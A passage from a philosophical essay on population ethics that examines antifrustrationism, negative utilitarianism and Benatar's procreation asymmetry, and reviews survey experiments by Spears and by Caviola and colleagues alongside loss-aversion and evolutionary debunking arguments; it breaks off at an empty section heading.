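Fehige's antifrustrationism implies that a life with a thousand satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish is worse than no life, much as Benatar's view implies that a blissful life with a pinprick is worse than no life. But Fehige's claim also applies to people who already exist. Benatar thinks a new pleasure benefits someone who is alive, but Fehige thinks that making a contented man want to go to the opera and then giving him a ticket does him no good.

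*Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* generalises Fehige's idea. Its central claim is that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reasons to create them, which is close to Frick's account of promises. The essay uses this claim to defend a Buddhist view of well-being and a similar modern view called tranquilism. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes Epicurean and Buddhist views on which the best experiences are those free of pain, fear, boredom and other disturbances. On these views, adding intense pleasure to such an experience doesn't make it better, so a woman resting contentedly on a bench is as well off as one enjoying her favourite symphony.

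Kate's case is persuasive partly because her wish is pointless and comes from a pill. Parents who teach a child to love music also create wishes that the child will later satisfy, and they believe they are doing the child good. Fehige's defenders could say that music benefits the child by keeping boredom away. That reply is harder to make about pleasures that nobody wished for. Suppose a contented man walking home smells fresh bread and enjoys it. He wasn't bored or hungry, and the smell relieved nothing, but his walk seems slightly better for it. If it is, happiness is more than the absence of disturbance.

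### Accepting pain for pleasure

People regularly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they run marathons or climb mountains with sore feet. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this against negative utilitarianism, and Woodard applies his objection to claims about value. Suppose a very hungry woman stays to see the end of a film, which gives her 10 extra units of happiness and 4 of suffering, so that she is better off by 6. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), staying has a moral value of 10 − 12 = −2. It is better for her and affects nobody else, but it makes the world worse. Ord finds this absurd. It conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which a change that is better for some people and worse for nobody cannot make an outcome worse. Woodard calls the objection powerful but not decisive, since other ethical claims that conflict with the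 principle still have supporters.

Mathison's view avoids the conflict by building the extra weight into well-being. If suffering counts three times as much *for the woman*, she is worse off by 2 if she stays, and staying is morally worse by the same amount. But then she is mistaken about her own good. If she knows what the hunger is like and would happily make the same choice again, that is evidence that k is less than 2.5 for this kind of suffering.

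Mayerfeld can say that the weight k is close to 1 for mild hunger and very large for torture. Ord's example would then show little, since hardly anybody would agree to be tortured for the sake of a film. Woodard finds a rising weight more plausible than a fixed one, because a fixed weight would make the importance of helping somebody drop suddenly at the point where suffering ends and happiness begins. If Popper objects only to outweighing one person's pain with another person's pleasure, he can say that the woman may trade her own pain for her own pleasure. He would then have an answer to Ord, but he would have to give up the idea that suffering has greater weight within a single life.

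### Is an empty world better?

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that a negative utilitarian ruler with a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to use it. If only suffering counts, killing everyone painlessly produces the best possible result. This is still the most common objection to negative utilitarianism.

Woodard thinks that Smart may have misread Popper, who said that promoting happiness is much less urgent than helping those who suffer, not that it doesn't matter. H. B. Acton, another defender of negative utilitarianism, allowed that making a happy man happier could sometimes be more urgent than relieving suffering that somebody had brought on himself. Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism imply that an empty world is better only if the inhabited one contains enough suffering. The village does with k at 3, but it would also do so with k at 1 if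 the villagers suffered more than they enjoyed. The philosopher Simon Knutsson adds that ordinary utilitarianism has similar implications, since it seems to favour killing everyone if happier beings would replace them.

Mogensen has two replies on behalf of the threshold version. The first is that the threshold may be so low that we can't be confident anybody will ever live such a terrible life. The second is that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity anyway, because which world is better doesn't by itself settle what we should do. The first reply depends on a convenient choice of threshold, because some people have already suffered terribly for years. The second is stronger, but it leaves in place the judgment that an empty world would be better, which Mogensen expects many people to find unacceptable.

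Allowing enough happiness to outweigh any suffering creates its own problem. If suffering counts k times as much as an equal amount of happiness, then for any fixed finite k, a world full of blissful people is worse than some world with a great many people in agony and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks it is good to create happy people, considers this the strongest objection to the view he favours.

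### What the weight implies about absent pleasure

Giving suffering a greater weight doesn't imply that absent pleasure is harmless. The world was worse without Mira when her suffering counted double, and it is still slightly worse without her with k at 3, when her life is worth 10 − 9 = 1. With k at 4 her life is worth −2, but raising her happiness to 1,000 units makes it worth 988. On Benatar's view, the extra happiness would make no difference to whether it is better that she exists.

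Strict negative utilitarianism implies that absent pleasure is not bad, even for people who exist. On the strict view, Ash lost nothing when his chocolate gave him no pleasure, unless he was upset about it. Benatar disagrees, because Ash existed and was deprived. Antifrustrationism comes closer to Benatar's view, since a pleasure that Ash wanted and didn't get counts as a frustrated wish, while the brother his parents never had has no wishes to frustrate.

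The difference between giving suffering greater weight and accepting the basic asymmetry is clearest in a life with no suffering. If somebody would have 1,000,000 units of happiness and no pain, S is zero and the size of k makes no difference. Somebody who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness will still think the world is better with that person in it, while Benatar is indifferent to whether that person exists.

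## What do people judge when asked about happy and unhappy lives?

Benatar expects most people to share his four judgments, and his critics appeal to common sense just as confidently when they call the Lucky Child lucky. Hardly anybody on either side has surveyed people to check. The main exceptions are the economist Dean Spears, who asked people whether a child's future happiness is a moral reason to have the child, and a team led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, which asked people to judge imagined worlds. The team included Andreas Mogensen, who devised the argument for a threshold.

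All of their participants were Americans, and most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. Caviola's team paid them between 35 and 45 cents. So the results are evidence about American online workers, and only weak evidence about "most people".

### A couple considering a third child

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, described a happy couple who have two children and are undecided about having another, seeing reasons for and against. He listed seven facts they might learn, such as that they will soon inherit a fortune or that the child would be especially good at sports. He was interested in only two of the facts. One was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and the other was that the child's life would be especially bad, full of suffering and not worth living. He added the other five to make an unusual task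 easier. Participants classified each fact as an ethical reason to have the child, an ethical reason not to, or ethically irrelevant.

This tests the procreation asymmetry in terms of reasons. Anyone who holds the strict version should say that the misery is a reason against having the child and that the happiness is irrelevant. Spears also asked a separate group to rate the two key facts on a nine-point scale from very strongly against to very strongly in favour.

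| Which facts matter morally? | Three options (232 people) | Nine-point scale (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the happiness and the misery | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the misery | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the happiness | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

These figures leave out the roughly one in ten respondents who gave answers like "a good life is a reason *not* to have a child". Spears assumed that these respondents weren't paying attention.

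Nearly four in five participants called the child's happiness a reason to have the child. This is some evidence against Benatar's judgment about reasons, but not against his judgment about duties, because Spears told participants that a reason need not settle the matter. Someone could count the happiness as a reason and still think that nobody has a duty to have happy children. Spears also didn't ask whether the reason sounded strange, or whether it held for the child's own sake.

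On the nine-point scale, participants on average gave the bad life more weight than the good one. The results fit the strict procreation asymmetry poorly. They fit McMahan's looser version better, on which happiness gives a weaker reason to create a life than suffering gives not to create one.

Spears found less support for the view that a child's happiness is a reason to have the child in a later experiment that used a different method. Each of the 426 participants considered a child whose quality of life would be a given number from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Each extra point raised the share who called the child's quality of life a reason to have the child by about 5 percentage points, and lowered the share who called it a reason against by about 9. So better lives counted for more, even among good lives. But the lines Spears fitted to the answers imply that about 75%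 saw the worst possible life as a reason against having the child, while only about 53% saw the best possible life as a reason in favour.

The share may have dropped from nearly four in five because the earlier participants judged both facts. Someone who has just said that misery matters may feel obliged to say the same of happiness. The effect of question order fits this explanation. About 80% said that both facts mattered when the bad life came first, compared with about 68% when the good life came first. The wording may also have contributed. In the later experiment, the "irrelevant" option added that the child's quality of life might matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality, which makes the option easier to choose.

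### Quick answers and reflective ones

Spears suspected that the procreation asymmetry appeals to people at first glance but loses its appeal when they think it over. He drew on the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that moral judgments come from two competing processes, one fast, automatic and emotional, the other slow and deliberate.

To tell the two apart, Spears used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people's first thought is 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

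In the first experiment, Spears compared people by how many of three puzzles they solved. Among those who solved none, asking about the good life first cut the share who said that both facts mattered by about 27 percentage points. Among those who solved all three, his estimates imply a cut of about 2 points. He reads this as a sign that some people feel drawn to the asymmetry and reason their way out of it. The estimates show more clearly that question order affected good puzzle-solvers less. Averaged over both orders, good puzzle-solvers were if anything slightly less likely than the others to say that both facts mattered.

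The later experiment gives better evidence, because Spears randomly assigned people to do the puzzles before or after the question about the child. Doing the puzzles first is supposed to put people in a reflective frame of mind. It made no difference to answers about bad lives. For good lives, the share who saw a reason to have the child rose more steeply with quality of life among people who did the puzzles first. At the top of the scale, about 56% of them saw a reason, against 38% of the others. However, if the order had no effect, a difference in steepness this large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

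### Aaron's objections

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that participants could have called the child's happiness a reason to have the child without rejecting the procreation asymmetry. A happy child is usually a joy to its parents and siblings, and some people have religious reasons for wanting children. Spears had tried to deal with the effects on the family in an experiment with 264 people, half of whom read that everybody except the baby would be equally well off either way. The extra sentence made no difference. Aaron replies that Spears added it only to the version with a 0-to-10 scale, where fewer people had seen a reason to have a happy child.

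His other objections are about the couple's indecision. They may be afraid that the child will be ill or miserable, and learning that it will be happy removes the fear. Happiness may also weaken a reason against having the child without being a reason in favour, as it does on Draper's view and on McMahan's fuller version of the procreation asymmetry. Someone who thinks that Mira's happiness makes up for her suffering, but gives her parents no reason to have her, had no suitable answer to choose. They would probably have chosen "a reason in favour", because "irrelevant" would be wrong and "a reason against" would be worse.

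The experiment with the scale partly answers this. If happiness only removed the fear of having a miserable child, a life of quality 7 should remove it about as well as a life of quality 9, yet participants more often counted the life of quality 9 in favour of having the child. But the result does not rule out the idea that more happiness weakens more of the reasons against having the child.

In *Reply to Aaron* (2022), Spears wrote that no questionnaire is perfect, and that an intuition is hardly an intuition if it takes so much philosophical care to isolate. He thinks support for the asymmetry is "partial, contingent, and, if Aaron is correct, malleable", whether a quarter, a half or three quarters of people share the intuition. By the same standard, support for the opposite view is malleable too, since it fell from nearly four in five to about half when Spears changed the method.

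### How many happy people make up for an unhappy one?

In 2001 the psychologists Rozin and Royzman ran a small early test of whether people give suffering more weight than happiness. They asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. Asked how long the pleasure would have to last, nobody named less than 800 minutes. Asked instead how many people would have to receive the pleasure, all but one said that no number would be enough. But pressing the button means hurting somebody, so the refusals may reflect a reluctance to inflict pain more than a view about how much pain counts.

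Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, avoided this by asking which worlds are good, regardless of who brings them about. They ran nine experiments and reported 5,776 participants in total, although the recruitment figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776. Of those, 4,191 passed the attention and comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, Study 1a, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of these people constantly feel as people do when they fall in love, and the rest constantly feel as if they were being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of each that would make it better for the world to exist than not. Other participants imagined that everybody has both kinds of experience, and gave the percentage of time spent in each. The average answers were 75.6% happy people and 75.0% happy time, or about three happy people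 for each unhappy one.

Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. Mathison found this problem in Mayerfeld's two drugs. So in Study 1b the researchers gave participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, where +1 was only slightly better than feeling nothing in particular and −1 only slightly worse. In Study 1c they told participants that the happiness and the suffering, both mild, were exactly equal in intensity, and that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. They excluded the four people who didn't accept this.

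The table's last column shows how someone would answer if they weighed happiness and suffering equally and took the scale literally, with "mild" as one point and "extreme" as 100.

| Experiment | Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Share required by equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| 1b | Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
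| 1b | Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| 1b | Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| 1c | Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy, equal intensity | 62% | Just over 50% |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people weigh suffering more than happiness, by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. The two middle rows of Study 1b don't fit this conclusion. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants accepted a world with 82 people at +1 for every 18 at −100. That is 82 units of happiness against 1,800 of suffering, so taken literally, they gave suffering less than a twentieth of the weight of happiness. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they still wanted a clear majority to be happy, though one happy person in a hundred would have balanced the suffering if the two counted equally. People seem to have started from the thought that most inhabitants should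 be happy and then adjusted the figure slightly, so their answers can't be converted into a weight.

Study 1c is the best evidence that people give suffering more weight than happiness, because it matches the intensities of the two. The 278 participants wanted 61.8% of people to be happy, or 60.4% of the time, which is about 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Tom's village would be worth having at a weight of 1.5, but not at the weight of 3 suggested by the torture experiment.

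### Averages, framing and the button

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. They were Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, and an anonymous experimental economist.

The anonymous evaluator objected that an average of different moral positions may not match anyone's actual position. In Study 1c the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, the answers that give happiness and suffering equal weight. For the overall average to be about 61%, the other participants must have averaged about 67%, or two happy people for each unhappy one. The average weight of 1.5 for suffering therefore combines people who weigh the two equally with people who, on average, count suffering double. In the torture experiment women also asked for more happiness than men did (78% against 72%), though in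 the other two experiments the difference could have been due to chance.

Bruers's objection is more damaging to the claim about weight. The researchers always asked what it would take for a world to be overall *positive*. Reinstein, summarising the evaluations for the Unjournal, reports that Bruers suggested also asking what would make a world overall *negative*. Somebody might want 62% of people to be happy before calling a world good, and 62% to be unhappy before calling it bad, and regard anything in between as neither. That person treats happiness and suffering the same way, but their answers in Studies 1a to 1c would be counted as giving greater weight to suffering. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), Bruers rates the research highly but notes that it doesn't address this sort of explanation.

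The wording of the question matters a great deal. In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people to imagine a button that creates a world with 10 people who generally suffer, and to say how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would press it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 for each person who suffers. This is more than thirty times the ratio in the torture experiment, even though the suffering sounds milder. Part of the gap is probably due to the difference between judging a world and being responsible for it, as Caviola and colleagues suspect, though they add that framing could also explain some of it.

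All of these results are about whether suffering has greater weight than happiness. Only the question about percentages of time comes close to Benatar's conclusion, because it is about whether it is better for a world of lives with both happiness and suffering to exist. Benatar would have to answer that no percentage of happy time is enough, but the average participant accepted lives that feel like torture for a quarter of the time.

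### Adding one person to a world

Studies 2a and 2b bear on the neutrality intuition and on the procreation asymmetry as a claim about value. In Study 2a, 157 people imagined a world of one million people at level 0, who feel neither good nor bad on balance. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one extra person at level 0, at +100 or at −100, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Study 2b repeated the experiment with 369 people from Prolific, another recruitment website. This time the world was either empty or had 10 billion people at level 0, and each participant considered either the happy person or the unhappy one before the neutral one.

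| World before the addition | Happy person added (+100) | Neutral person added (0) | Unhappy person added (−100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

Anyone who shares the neutrality intuition should rate the happy person's arrival at about 4, unless +100 lies above their neutral range. The average ratings were clearly higher in every case. They were also about as far above 4 for the happy person as below it for the unhappy person, with differences small enough to be due to chance, so the averages show no evidence of the procreation asymmetry.

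The neutral person's rating of 4.23 is only slightly above 4, but the difference is statistically reliable. Benatar holds that it is worse to exist without pleasure or pain than never to exist, so he should expect a rating below 4. Perhaps participants see some value in life itself, or imagine that a newcomer is company for others, though the rating was still 4.25 in the empty world, where there were no others. The difference from 4 almost disappeared when the world already had 10 billion people. Some participants may also have misunderstood the scale. In a later experiment, 159 of 622 recruits wrongly answered a question about how somebody at level 0 feels, and 96 of them thought that such a person is extremely unhappy. In Study 2a the researchers described the neutral life in words, which should have reduced this confusion.

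The symmetric ratings are surprising because people gave extra weight to suffering in Studies 1a to 1c. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to it. On Bruers's account, the earlier result could come from the one-sided question, in which case there may be no difference to explain. A seven-point scale may also be too crude to reveal weights. Someone who thinks the miserable life is three times as bad as the happy life is good can still rate the first one point below the middle and the second one point above it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people think the happy life makes the world better, but weak evidence about how much suffering counts.

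These judgments are also about the value of worlds, not about what anybody ought to do. Caviola and colleagues point out that the same people might think it forbidden to create the miserable person, and good but optional to create the happy one. This view is close to Chappell's, and it is consistent with Benatar's judgment about duties but contradicts his claim about absent pleasure.

### Larger populations and contradictory answers

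In Study 3a, 789 people made choices much like the one between Smart's two universes. They compared civilisations of different sizes and were asked to imagine them free of overcrowding and shortages. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), those who judged happy civilisations gave an average of 5.12 for 10,000 people over 1,000, and 4.33 for 10 million over one million. Smart's preference for the larger population is therefore common at that size, though mild. But for 10 billion over one billion the average was 3.71, a slight preference for fewer happy people.

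Participants' preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation grew steadily with size, with ratings falling from 3.04 to 2.32. Greater concern about suffering may not be the only reason, because participants also preferred fewer neutral people at the largest size, and several mentioned crowding in their comments. The difference between happiness and suffering remained when the researchers allowed for each person's attitude to neutral populations.

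People also care about averages. In Study 3b, 825 participants chose between pairs such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40. The total is 240,000 either way, but they clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. When the populations were unhappy, they preferred the larger, less miserable one. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. When asked for the figure, 35% of those who judged happy populations and 26% of those who judged unhappy ones got it right, and more than a third gave 60 and 40 as the totals. The preferences were the same among people who got every calculation right, so the anonymous evaluator goes too far, for this experiment, in taking such errors as a sign that some answers may be random behaviour by people whom the researchers had forced into a utilitarian framework.

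Preferring better averages has a bizarre consequence. In Study 3d, participants compared two civilisations. One had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The other had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10, so it contained a great deal more suffering but had a better average. Participants on average judged the second civilisation better, even when the additional people were at −90. Benatar, classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians would all say that it is worse.

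When asked a general question, the same people gave the opposite answer, that it is bad (3.31 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle) for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they are less unhappy than the current average. Among those who judged unhappy populations, 35% contradicted themselves outright in this way. *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022) reports a study of this kind of conflict, in which 543 people endorsed principles about populations and then judged cases that might clash with them. They tended to favor their judgments about the cases over the principles. Benatar asks readers to do the reverse, by keeping the basic asymmetry and giving up their view of the Lucky Child.

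Reflection also changed answers in Caviola's experiments. In Studies 3c and 3d, the researchers told half of the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. The reflective half gave more weight to total happiness and suffering and less to averages. In the choice between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion at +50, the gut-reaction group averaged 2.91 and the reflective group 3.55, where a lower score means a stronger preference for the 1,000. Even the reflective group leaned towards the smaller, happier population.

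The checks in Study 3d required participants to accept that lives above zero are worth living and that lives below zero are not. The researchers excluded from the main analysis 16 people who rejected the claim about good lives and 67 who rejected the claim about bad ones. Some had no doubt misread the question, but the checks might also have excluded people who agreed with Benatar that no life is worth starting, or who thought that even a miserable life has value. When the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone included, the pattern was the same. The anonymous evaluator in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) adds that a scale of happiness and suffering leaves out much of what makes a life go well. Caviola and colleagues concede this, giving the example of Van Gogh, whose life may have contained more suffering than happiness and still have been worth living.

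### The question about absent pain

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments. Reinstein searched for follow-up work on Caviola's paper and found none, and he recommends new surveys in other countries with differently worded questions. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a more recent, related survey in which respondents judged how important it is to raise somebody's wellbeing from different points on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction. That survey is relevant at most to whether helping the miserable matters more than helping the contented, and it concerns people who already exist.

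Neither Spears nor Caviola's team asked directly whether the absence of pain is good when nobody exists to enjoy it. Study 2b comes closest. Participants who say that a miserable person makes an empty world worse must accept that the world is better without that person, which is Benatar's third claim if we read it impersonally. Participants who say that a happy person makes an empty world better must accept that the world is worse without that person, which contradicts his fourth claim on the same reading. But Benatar rejects the impersonal reading, and both people in the experiment have lives at the extreme ends of the scale. His view and common opinion differ most about ordinary lives like Mira's, which contain pain but are good as a whole.

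Researchers could test this directly by describing a couple who decide not to have Mira and asking separately whether it is good that her 3 units of suffering never occur and whether it is bad that her 10 units of happiness never occur. Some participants would need to answer only one of the questions, since Spears found that the order of two such questions changes the answers. The researchers could also ask about regret for a child the couple never had and sadness about an empty planet. Two of Benatar's four judgments are about those feelings, which neither set of experiments measured.

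## How far can judgments about imagined lives be trusted?

Surveys can show how many people share a judgment, but even a common judgment may be a bad guide, because human psychology might produce it whether or not it is true. A debunking argument is an argument that a judgment is weak evidence because of how it came about. Suppose a man prefers the more expensive of two wines, then remembers that he saw the prices before tasting. The expensive wine may still be better, but his preference is no longer much of a reason to think so.

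Benatar's critics say that the four supporting judgments come from a fear of loss or from failures of imagination. Benatar says that people approve of having children because evolution and optimism incline them to. Either argument has to explain the judgment people actually make and show that they would make it even if it were false. The explanation from price labels meets both conditions, since the labels would push the man towards the expensive wine whichever wine was better.

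### Does a fear of loss explain the four judgments?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In *Against Anti-natalism*, Chappell says that loss aversion, risk aversion and fear of blame come naturally to people, while appreciating chances to do good takes effort. The blog essay *My Argument Against Benatar* applies loss aversion to the four judgments, arguing that creating a miserable person looks like adding a loss to the world, while failing to create a happy person looks like missing a gain. Caution about losses probably helped our ancestors survive, but the essay finds no reason to think it also leads people to moral truths.

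The best-known measurements come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money, in three one-hour sessions. In one task, the students said how large the prize would have to be for them to accept a coin toss that might lose them $100. The median answer was $202. From the choices, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x has a subjective value of x^0.88, while a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A gain of 100 therefore has a subjective value of about 58, and a loss of 100 has a value of about −130.

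This formula treats never existing as the starting point, happiness as a gain and suffering as a loss. Nobody has shown that it applies to possible people, but if it did, it would give the following results for three children from earlier sections.

| Child | Happiness and suffering | Felt value of the happiness | Felt value of the suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 3 and 10 | 2.6 | −17.1 | −14.4 |
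| Mira | 10 and 3 | 7.6 | −5.9 | 1.7 |
| Lucky Child | 1,000,000 and 100 | About 190,500 | −130 | About 190,400 |

Loss aversion predicts that people will strongly oppose creating Leo, slightly favour creating Mira, and be delighted with the Lucky Child. It therefore gives absent happiness some weight, though a reduced one, whereas Benatar's judgments give it none. Someone who felt a gain of 100 as 58 would not find it strange to have a child for the child's own sake, or to regret, for the child's sake, not having had a happy child. Loss aversion fits McMahan's looser version of the procreation asymmetry better than it fits Benatar's judgments.

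A critic could add that people ignore small reasons when there are larger ones. Suppose Mira's parents would lose 5 units of their own happiness by having her, and would feel this as a loss of about 9. That would far outweigh the 1.7 in her favour, even though her 7 units exceed their 5 on a plain count. This might explain why nobody feels a duty to have her, but it doesn't explain why it would be strange to mention her happiness as a reason for having her.

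Loss aversion may still exaggerate the difference between suffering and happiness, but showing that it does requires some reason to think the extra weight on suffering is a mistake. With money, there is a fairly clear standard, because losing $100 and then finding $100 leaves a bank balance where it started. There is no agreed standard for how much happiness cancels a given amount of suffering, so people who give suffering more weight may be right to do so. But people also give extra weight to losses of money, where it is harder to justify. That is some reason to suspect that they would overweight suffering even if it counted for no more than happiness.

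*My Argument Against Benatar* goes further and questions whether preferences about loss are moral judgments, comparing them to a preference for apples. The comparison is weak because, although refusing to bet your savings is a matter of self-interest, thinking it wrong to create a child who will suffer is a judgment about how people may treat someone else.

### Risk aversion

Risk aversion cannot explain Benatar's four judgments, because they are about children who would certainly be happy or certainly miserable. It is relevant, though, to another of his arguments, that parents play "Russian roulette" with their children's lives.

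People's attitude to risk depends on whether they face a gain or a loss, and on how likely it is. Nearly all of Tversky and Kahneman's students avoided risk when they would probably win but took risks when they would probably lose. When the chance of winning or losing was small, the pattern usually reversed. The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100.

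Suppose a couple's child would have a 95% chance of a life worth 100 and a 5% chance of a life worth −100. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the couple would treat the 95% chance as about 0.79 and the 5% chance as about 0.11. Combined with their estimates of how people value gains and losses, this makes the good prospect feel like 46 and the bad one like −14. The good prospect actually outweighs the bad one by 19 to 1, but to the couple it seems to do so by only about 3 to 1. They are too pessimistic, but they still favour having the child.

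The students were gambling with their own imaginary money. Benatar objects that parents impose the risk on someone who never agreed to it, and a person could reasonably be more careful with someone else's life than with their own.

### How well established is loss aversion?

Many later experiments have produced results close to Tversky and Kahneman's. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. On average, people gave losses 1.955 times as much weight as gains, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

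How an experiment presents the choices can also affect whether people show loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, first reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion for small amounts. In the original task, the gains and losses differed in size, the losses appeared in increasing order, and participants may have favoured keeping things as they were. Zeif and Yechiam then removed these features, which had made the losses stand out, and found no loss aversion for small amounts in five experiments with 2,001 people. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, describe studies in which loss aversion disappears or reverses when the context of the choice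 changes.

Findings on framing, which means describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss, are also mixed. Earlier reports suggested that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, but Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, found evidence that the framing makes no difference. In a field experiment reported in *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026), however, university students did better throughout the semester when the scoring was framed as losses.

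Loss aversion is therefore common, but its strength depends on the situation, and none of this research concerned people who might never exist. If loss aversion does affect judgments about such people, changing the starting point should change the answers. Happy inhabitants look like a gain when the starting point is an empty planet, but the same happiness looks like something to lose when the starting point is a thriving planet about to become empty. Critics of Benatar could test this but seem not to have done so.

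### Absent people, large numbers and tired parents

People may also feel nothing about an empty island because they have nobody to picture. *My Argument Against Benatar* points out that suffering people come to mind more easily than happy people who might have existed. This explains well the judgments about distant places and regret, because in both cases the person who suffers exists and the happy person does not. It also gives a reason to distrust those judgments, because absent people would be hard to picture whether or not their missing happiness mattered.

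This explanation doesn't help with Benatar's other two judgments. When a couple wonder whether to have a child, neither Leo nor Mira exists yet, and Leo is no easier to picture than Mira. If a lack of feeling is a poor guide to the value of absent happiness, it is an equally poor guide to the value of absent pain, as Benatar already accepts.

People may also misjudge large numbers. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people resist the repugnant conclusion partly because they cannot grasp how large its population is. Somebody imagining a planet that could hold ten billion happy people may feel much as he would if it could hold ten million. In the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, people's preference for larger happy populations did fade as the numbers grew. But their dislike of larger unhappy populations became stronger, which a simple failure to grasp numbers would not predict. Three of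 Benatar's four judgments are about small numbers of children, so trouble with large numbers could undermine only the one about distant places.

What parents go through can affect people's answers even when a philosopher has told them to ignore it. A reader can agree to suppose that a child would be no burden and still think of pregnancy, sleepless nights and school fees. Pummer's button, which creates happy people far away, avoids this problem better than a story about a couple does, because nobody has to raise the people it creates. But Benatar observes that children also bring their parents, grandparents and siblings so much joy that people find it hard to believe that having them could be wrong. So thoughts of family life may make one reader reluctant to recognise a duty to have a happy child, and make another too ready to count the child's happiness as a reason for having one.

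### Has evolution made people approve of having children?

Benatar's main debunking argument appeals to evolution. Muusavi quotes his claim that there is "excellent reason" to think that intuitions in favour of having children come from non-rational psychological forces. People who think it wrong to have children tend to have fewer of them, so over many generations evolution should favour those who approve of it.

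The argument easily meets one of the two conditions, because if evolution did produce this approval, it would have done so whether or not existence harms the child. It is less clear that evolution had to produce an opinion about having children. Benatar himself writes that people usually come into existence because of sex, without anyone deciding to create them. Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, supports him with an estimate that 49% of births in the United States in 2001 were unintended. A desire for sex, together with a tendency to love babies once they are born, could keep a species going even if nobody thought about whether having children was good. *My Argument Against Benatar* makes the same point and calls it a bold claim that people could inherit a specific belief. They could, however, inherit a fondness for babies that influences their opinions.

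Benatar has another argument that the usual intuitions are unreliable. He asks how reliable an intuition can be if it allows great harm that parents could have avoided without any loss to the person harmed. Muusavi, who defends Benatar, notices "a whiff of circularity" in this argument. Someone who rejects both the basic asymmetry and Benatar's low opinion of human life doesn't believe that parents inflict great harm, so the question gives her no reason to doubt her intuition.

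*My Argument Against Benatar* argues that the judgments behind the basic asymmetry may also have evolved, since caution about losses helps people survive. Benatar would then have to either reject evolved judgments, including his own evidence, or accept them and count people's approval of having children as evidence against his view.

Evolution would have done little to remove the four judgments, because they discourage people from having children only if those people draw Benatar's conclusion from them, and most people who accept them go on having children. Their survival therefore gives little reason to think they are true, as it might if evolution had worked against them.

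Rejecting every judgment with an evolutionary history would also mean rejecting much of what the two sides agree on. Trisel describes people born without the ability to feel pain, who bite deep into their tongues, burn themselves and often die in childhood. The surgeon Paul Brand gave patients who had lost their sense of pain artificial sensors that set off a loud noise or flashing lights, but the patients ignored the warnings or switched them off, because pain protects us only by being hard to bear. If our judgment that pain is bad were worthless as evidence because it evolved, Benatar would lose his first claim along with the others. It seems more sensible to say that a person who burns her hand knows that the pain is bad by feeling it, however she came to be able to feel it. But someone who enjoys a meal knows in the same way that the pleasure is good, and neither experience is evidence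 about the value of pains and pleasures that nobody has.

### Do people overrate their own lives?

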